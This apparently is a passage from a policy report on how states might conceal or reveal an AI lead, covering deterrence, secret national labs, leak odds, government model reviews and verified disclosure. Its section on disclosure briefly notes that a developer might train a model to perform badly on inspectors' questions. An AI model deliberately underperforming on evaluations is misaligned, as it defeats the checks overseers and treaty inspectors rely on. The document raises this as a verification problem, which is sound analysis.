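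This reasoning is weakest when an AI ability threatens the nuclear arsenal itself. If a rival believed that the leader could soon find all the rival's missile submarines, L would go back up to 100 and the tipping point would fall to 50%, even with C at 50. Fearon may be right that an attack on the submarines would not work, but Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same volume that political leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. The AI leader would not correct a mistaken belief by staying silent.

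Nuclear weapons are also unlikely to stop the easiest forms of sabotage, because no government would risk nuclear war over a spoiled training run that might have been an accident. Rivals could accept the lead in the sense of not going to war over it, while continuing to steal models and interfere with their development.

A leader could discourage sabotage by making it less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, back up and defend its own systems. He sees this resilience as the counterpart of the guaranteed retaliation that kept the nuclear peace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly aims to deter conflict by making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack.

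The analogy is only partial, since a data centre that survives an attack does not punish the attacker. Resilience does remove much of the benefit of striking, which may be enough to deter an attack that already had doubtful value. But Hendrycks and Khoja would read heavy defences as a sign of hostile intent, and a rival that saw such defences being built might strike before they were finished. Defences are least provocative when the leader builds them early, while the lead is small and rivals still expect to catch up.

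A nuclear-armed rival that loses confidence in its deterrent also has choices short of attacking the leader's data centres. It can build more submarines or missiles, though that takes years. In the meantime it can disperse its weapons and prepare to launch them at shorter notice, which makes them harder to destroy but increases the risk that it will fire them by mistake.

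## Which ambiguous AI postures could last

A government with an AI lead has to decide how to defend it and how much of it to show rivals. An ability can deter rivals only if they know about it, but once they know, they may find a way to counter it. Armed forces have long faced this choice with secret weapons. Two political scientists devised a test for those cases, and it gives different results for different kinds of AI secrets.

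### When states show a hidden capability

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) study "clandestine capabilities", which depend on the adversary not knowing about them. A new tank still works after the adversary has seen it, but a method of jamming missiles may become useless once the adversary learns which weakness it exploits. Green and Long argue that in peacetime a state should hide a capability that it cannot replace and that an adversary could quickly counter, but can show one that it could replace and that an adversary would struggle to counter.

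The United States first concealed and later revealed its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, as Long explains in the 2021 International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In the 1960s officials kept the ability secret because it gave a warning of major war that the United States could hardly get any other way, and because they expected the Soviet Union to fix the weakness easily if it found out. The spy John Walker gave the secret away, and the Soviet navy developed longer-range missiles that its submarines could fire from safer waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the ability and was confident that the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quieter submarines. American admirals then discussed the ability in testimony to Congress to persuade Moscow that it could not keep up.

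A rough formula captures the test. Let V be the value of the capability over its useful life of T years, u the share of that value that the state could not get in another way, and t the years an adversary would need to counter it. Revealing the capability is worthwhile if the political gain P satisfies

$$P > u \times V \times \frac{T-t}{T}$$

Suppose V is 100, T is ten years and u is 0.9. The loss from revealing the capability is 72 if the adversary needs two years to respond, but only 18 if it needs eight. A political gain of 30 would justify revealing it only in the second case.

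With AI, u may matter more than t. The owner of a flawed program can often repair it within weeks, so a state that knows of only one flaw should keep it secret. But if the state's model can find new flaws on demand, each one is easy to replace. With u at 0.1, the state loses at most 10 by revealing a flaw, even if the rival repairs it immediately. The state could reveal a few flaws to prove that it can find more, and the rival would probably find this more convincing than a leaked test score.

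A rival cannot cancel a general AI lead by fixing a weakness. It has to catch up, which it is already trying to do, so by this test a state loses little by revealing the lead. The test is incomplete here, because the rival might also respond with theft or preventive sabotage, or copy the capability once it knows the capability is possible. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses this last risk.

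In Long's view, a state is unlikely to gain much by revealing a capability during a crisis, because the adversary can back down, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. A rival only a few months behind in AI could return sooner.

A state can also reveal a capability while hiding how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends this mixture and gives the example of China's newer destroyers, which look like their American counterparts, though outsiders cannot tell how well they would fight. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis similarly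 showed rivals a result but revealed very little about the model.

### Four postures compared

The durations below are rough judgements based on how long comparable secrets have lasted.

| Posture | Who must stay quiet | What would reveal it | How long it could hold | Would it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly secret national project | Everyone who works on it, builds it or supplies it | Heat and power use, missing researchers, a leak | Months at frontier scale, perhaps years for a small team | No |
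| Acknowledged project of undisclosed level | Officials, and staff who see test results | Leaks, published results, visible use | Decades for the official silence, but months for a lead that the state does not renew | Weakly, and it may provoke |
| Silence about one ability | A small team, and anyone else who finds the same thing | Use, rediscovery, a need to warn the public | Months to a few years for each discovery | No |
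| Silence about military use | Armed forces and their contractors | A mistaken attack, a court case, staff protests | Decades as a general rule, but months for some uses | Slightly |

The scale a wholly secret project needs to stay ahead makes it hard to hide. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists three common objections to the idea that a company could secretly let AI improve itself very quickly. Developers might need to learn from large numbers of customers, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. A state could replace customers with its own soldiers and civil servants, but then many thousands of people would have used the secret model.

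A state might be able to hide the power use of a large AI site by running it without connecting it to the public grid, though it would still have to get rid of the heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. If chip efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, the same amount of computing would need only about 51 MW after two years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the size of the risk from secret projects as an open research question.

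Even a short period of secrecy could be valuable. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. It expects a company to keep AGI secret for some months by default, with only its leaders, its security staff and a few teams knowing about the latest systems. That is longer than the recent delays of several weeks to a few months, but a company with AGI would have more reason to wait.

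A government comes closest to Israel's posture when it acknowledges an AI project without disclosing how capable its AI is. Employees can say where they work, the government can buy chips openly, and officials have not denied anything that satellite photographs of the site could show. A leaked test score would embarrass the government for a few weeks and then go out of date. But the posture would deter hardly anyone, because evidence strong enough to convince rivals might also frighten them into sabotage.

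A state can refuse to comment on a single ability for as long as it likes, as GCHQ did, while its individual discoveries lose their value one after another.

Silence about military use of AI is the easiest posture to keep up, because soldiers expect it and the public already knows that such models exist. Commercial staff are the most likely to break it. In September 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Journalists revealed the company's role about six months later, in March 2018. Thousands of employees protested, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon lost a supplier and some secrecy, but kept the capability by using other contractors.

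Armed forces also need practice. Holmes points out that a completely secret weapon may perform badly because its users have never trained with it. Green and Long quote an American war-gamer who called such capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they would work without knowing what they were. Training with an AI system will help units use it better, but more people will then know about it. As with a US warship, ambiguity about the system adds little deterrence. An enemy that cannot rule out the weapon may act more carefully, but it was probably assuming the worst already.

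### What governments already keep quiet

The United States has started to set up the procedures that a posture of this kind would need. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the 1 August deadline for finishing a voluntary scheme to evaluate AI models, which gives the government a 30-day preview of frontier models. The White House classified the tests and thresholds. It left the framework itself unclassified but did not publish it, and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

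Secret thresholds help a government that wants to say little. If the thresholds were public, journalists could ask whether a particular model had crossed one, and a yes would give rivals a rough measure of the model's abilities.

The NSA has a central role. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. In December VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check the claim or judge how capable those models were.

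The NSA came close to neither confirming nor denying its part in the encryption affair. It disputed the reports that it had requested a pause, but it did not say whether it had, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

These arrangements fall short of opacity because the companies still advertise what their models can do, and the government has publicly boasted of American AI. VandeHei thinks it is not entirely clear why officials keep the reviews quiet, and protecting the public may be as important a reason as hiding anything from China. But opacity requires a government to know what its country has, and one that tests models before release comes much closer to that than one that learns about them from company announcements. Under a voluntary scheme, companies can still withhold from the government a model they never plan to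 release.

Secrecy about AI has already brought objections in the United States. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. Congress took decades to ask publicly about Israel's bombs, but it seems unlikely to wait that long to ask about American companies whose products its voters use and whose shares they buy.

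China reviews AI products more openly. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules do not cover models that an organisation uses only internally. Chinese security agencies could examine such models under other powers. Foreigners would be unlikely to find out, because Chinese officials face no hostile legislature and few journalists there could publish an account like VandeHei's. A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no secret reviews take place. The American think tank CSBA notes that China, like Russia, already discloses its military capabilities selectively.

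### A laboratory that goes silent

Suppose that a government nationalises its country's leading AI laboratory. It leaves the existing products on sale but releases no new models or papers, and it refuses every question about what the laboratory has. At the takeover, the laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it then works at s times the competitor's pace, its lead after t months is

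$$L = 3 + (s-1)t$$

With more chips and heavy use of AI in its own research, the laboratory might progress 1.5 times as fast as the competitor. If good researchers leave and isolation slows those who remain, it might progress only 0.75 times as fast.

| Months after the takeover | Lead at 1.5 times the pace | Lead at 0.75 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 4.5 months | About 2 months |
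| 6 | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 12 | 9 months | None |
| 24 | 15 months | 3 months behind |

Rivals learn more in the first month after a government takes over a laboratory than they will for a long time afterward. The takeover is public, because the government has to compensate shareholders and reassure customers. Some employees leave because they refuse to work under secrecy rules, and others because they have the wrong nationality. All of them know what the laboratory had on their last day. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies looking for covert AI projects could interview researchers and people close to them, and search financial records for signs of hiring or rented chips. A rival's intelligence service could do this without a treaty.

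By the third month, that information is becoming outdated. The laboratory's researchers are missing from conferences, and competitors notice that it has stopped recruiting openly. By the sixth month, satellite images show its data centres still growing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that an American project should track Chinese progress through data-centre power use, chip smuggling and lists of important researchers. China could track an American project the same way. Such evidence shows that the laboratory is busy, but not whether s is 1.5 or 0.75.

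The silence would be more revealing if the government had tried to keep the takeover itself secret. If the laboratory used to release a model every two months on average, at random intervals, and nothing had changed, the chance of no release would be 22% over three months, 5% over six and 0.25% over a year. After six months, rivals would reasonably suspect a change.

Georgy Flerov's letter to Stalin about the missing fission papers shows that such a suspicion can be only partly right. According to the Linda Hall Library, German scientists had also published nothing for two years, and Flerov concluded that both sides in the war must be working on a bomb. He was right about the Americans and the British, but Germany kept only a small uranium project and decided, in effect, not to build a bomb. Papers were missing on both sides because of secrecy, so their absence didn't show how much progress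 either side had made.

His discovery may not have influenced the Soviet government either. The library writes that Stalin promptly set up a programme, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The historian David Holloway says in the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* that a spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 concluding that a bomb was feasible. The government did not act on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Beria suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study in September 1942, after other intelligence arrived, and began a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Rivals of the nationalised laboratory might similarly notice its silence early but do little until they saw what it had built.

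By the twelfth month competitors have overtaken the products that the laboratory left on sale, so outsiders can no longer use those products to judge its best model. The main danger is now a leak. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.2% chance of talking in a year, the rate estimated earlier for AI companies, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 86%. At the rate estimated for Dimona, it is 2%. The real figure would depend on how far the state could impose the discipline of a weapons programme on people who had joined a private company. The government may also have started to use the laboratory's models, and rivals may see it repair flaws that nobody had reported.

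After two years, a well-informed rival could believe that the laboratory was anywhere from 15 months ahead to three months behind. Analysts could calculate roughly how much plutonium Dimona made, which limited the range of their estimates of Israel's arsenal. With a hidden AI project, each month of silence widens the range, and the rival's cautious generals will plan for the largest lead they think possible. If the project is going badly, the government faces a rival that fears a lead it doesn't have.

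A state that wanted secrecy would therefore keep releasing respectable models a few months behind its best ones and letting its researchers publish papers on subjects that no longer mattered, rather than suddenly stopping both.

### What would make silence last longer

The government in this example funds the laboratory, so the laboratory doesn't have to impress investors or customers. The government could also make leaks less likely by moving the most sensitive work to a small, isolated staff. At the AI companies' leak rate, the chance of a leak is 86% a year with 1,000 people and about 18% with 100, although a small team would have to rely heavily on its models to keep up.

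Better security would protect the lead from theft. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, circulated in the White House in 2025, that found all new American sites vulnerable to such espionage. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a national project would need purpose-built, fortress-like data centres.

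*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority, and also supported tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security. Security measures like these are expensive and may slow research, so they could reduce s even as they protect what the laboratory has achieved.

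Ambiguity would be easier to sustain with fewer competitors, because independent rediscovery would take longer and rivals would have fewer public models to compare with the hidden one. A government can merge domestic laboratories but not foreign ones, and merging might also remove some of the competition that had put the country ahead.

A tacit bargain like the one Nixon and Meir reached in 1969 would be the hardest posture to arrange. The United States and China might each avoid announcing a decisive lead, demonstrating AI against the other's nuclear forces or publicly demanding an account of the other's best models. Both governments would then face less pressure at home to speed up. But the United States was Israel's protector and did not fear its bombs, whereas the United States and China would each worry that the other was using the silence to get ahead. Training runs are also much harder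 to observe than nuclear tests. Such a bargain could probably last only while both countries believed that the gap between them was small.

A bargain between allies is more plausible. Britain, for example, depends on American intelligence and had its own reasons to keep quiet about the encryption weaknesses of 2026. Allies that expect to share the benefits of an American lead might choose not to ask how large it is. That would spare the US government some awkward questions, but it would not reassure China.

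### The case for verified disclosure

A state could instead let outsiders check its general level of AI and publish their findings. If the laboratory in the example was in fact even with its competitors after a year, disclosure would stop rivals from preparing for a nine-month lead. It could also keep the state itself out of a needless race. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. For example, the project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

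Green and Long's test supports this kind of disclosure, because a rival cannot erase a general lead just by learning about it. The state could still keep quiet about particular software flaws and ciphers.

Opponents can reply that inspectors would learn too much. *Dual Use Deception* explains that arms agreements depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how closely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. If outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, inspections have to be more intrusive. If the technology is closely integrated, a state that proves it is complying may expose information about its other capabilities.

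AI is hard to inspect without exposing sensitive information. Because the same chips serve so many purposes, an inspector would need to see a great deal, and might learn training methods, customers' secrets and which power lines are vulnerable to attack. A weak state has a further reason to refuse inspection, since proof of its weakness could invite pressure from states that had held back because they were unsure of its strength.

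Disclosure can also be incomplete. Inspectors might test one model while a better one runs at another site, or the developer might have trained the model to do badly on the inspectors' questions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a covert project. Both would work best in countries whose governments were not running the project.

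A limited version avoids some of these dangers. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the public an estimate of the company's pace without revealing its training methods or where its chips are. Two governments could start in a similar way by agreeing on tests that each would run on its own machines while the other's experts watched. A government that was far ahead would have the most reason to reassure its rivals and the most to lose if they copied its methods, so it would probably offer test results long before it let foreign inspectors into its data centres.
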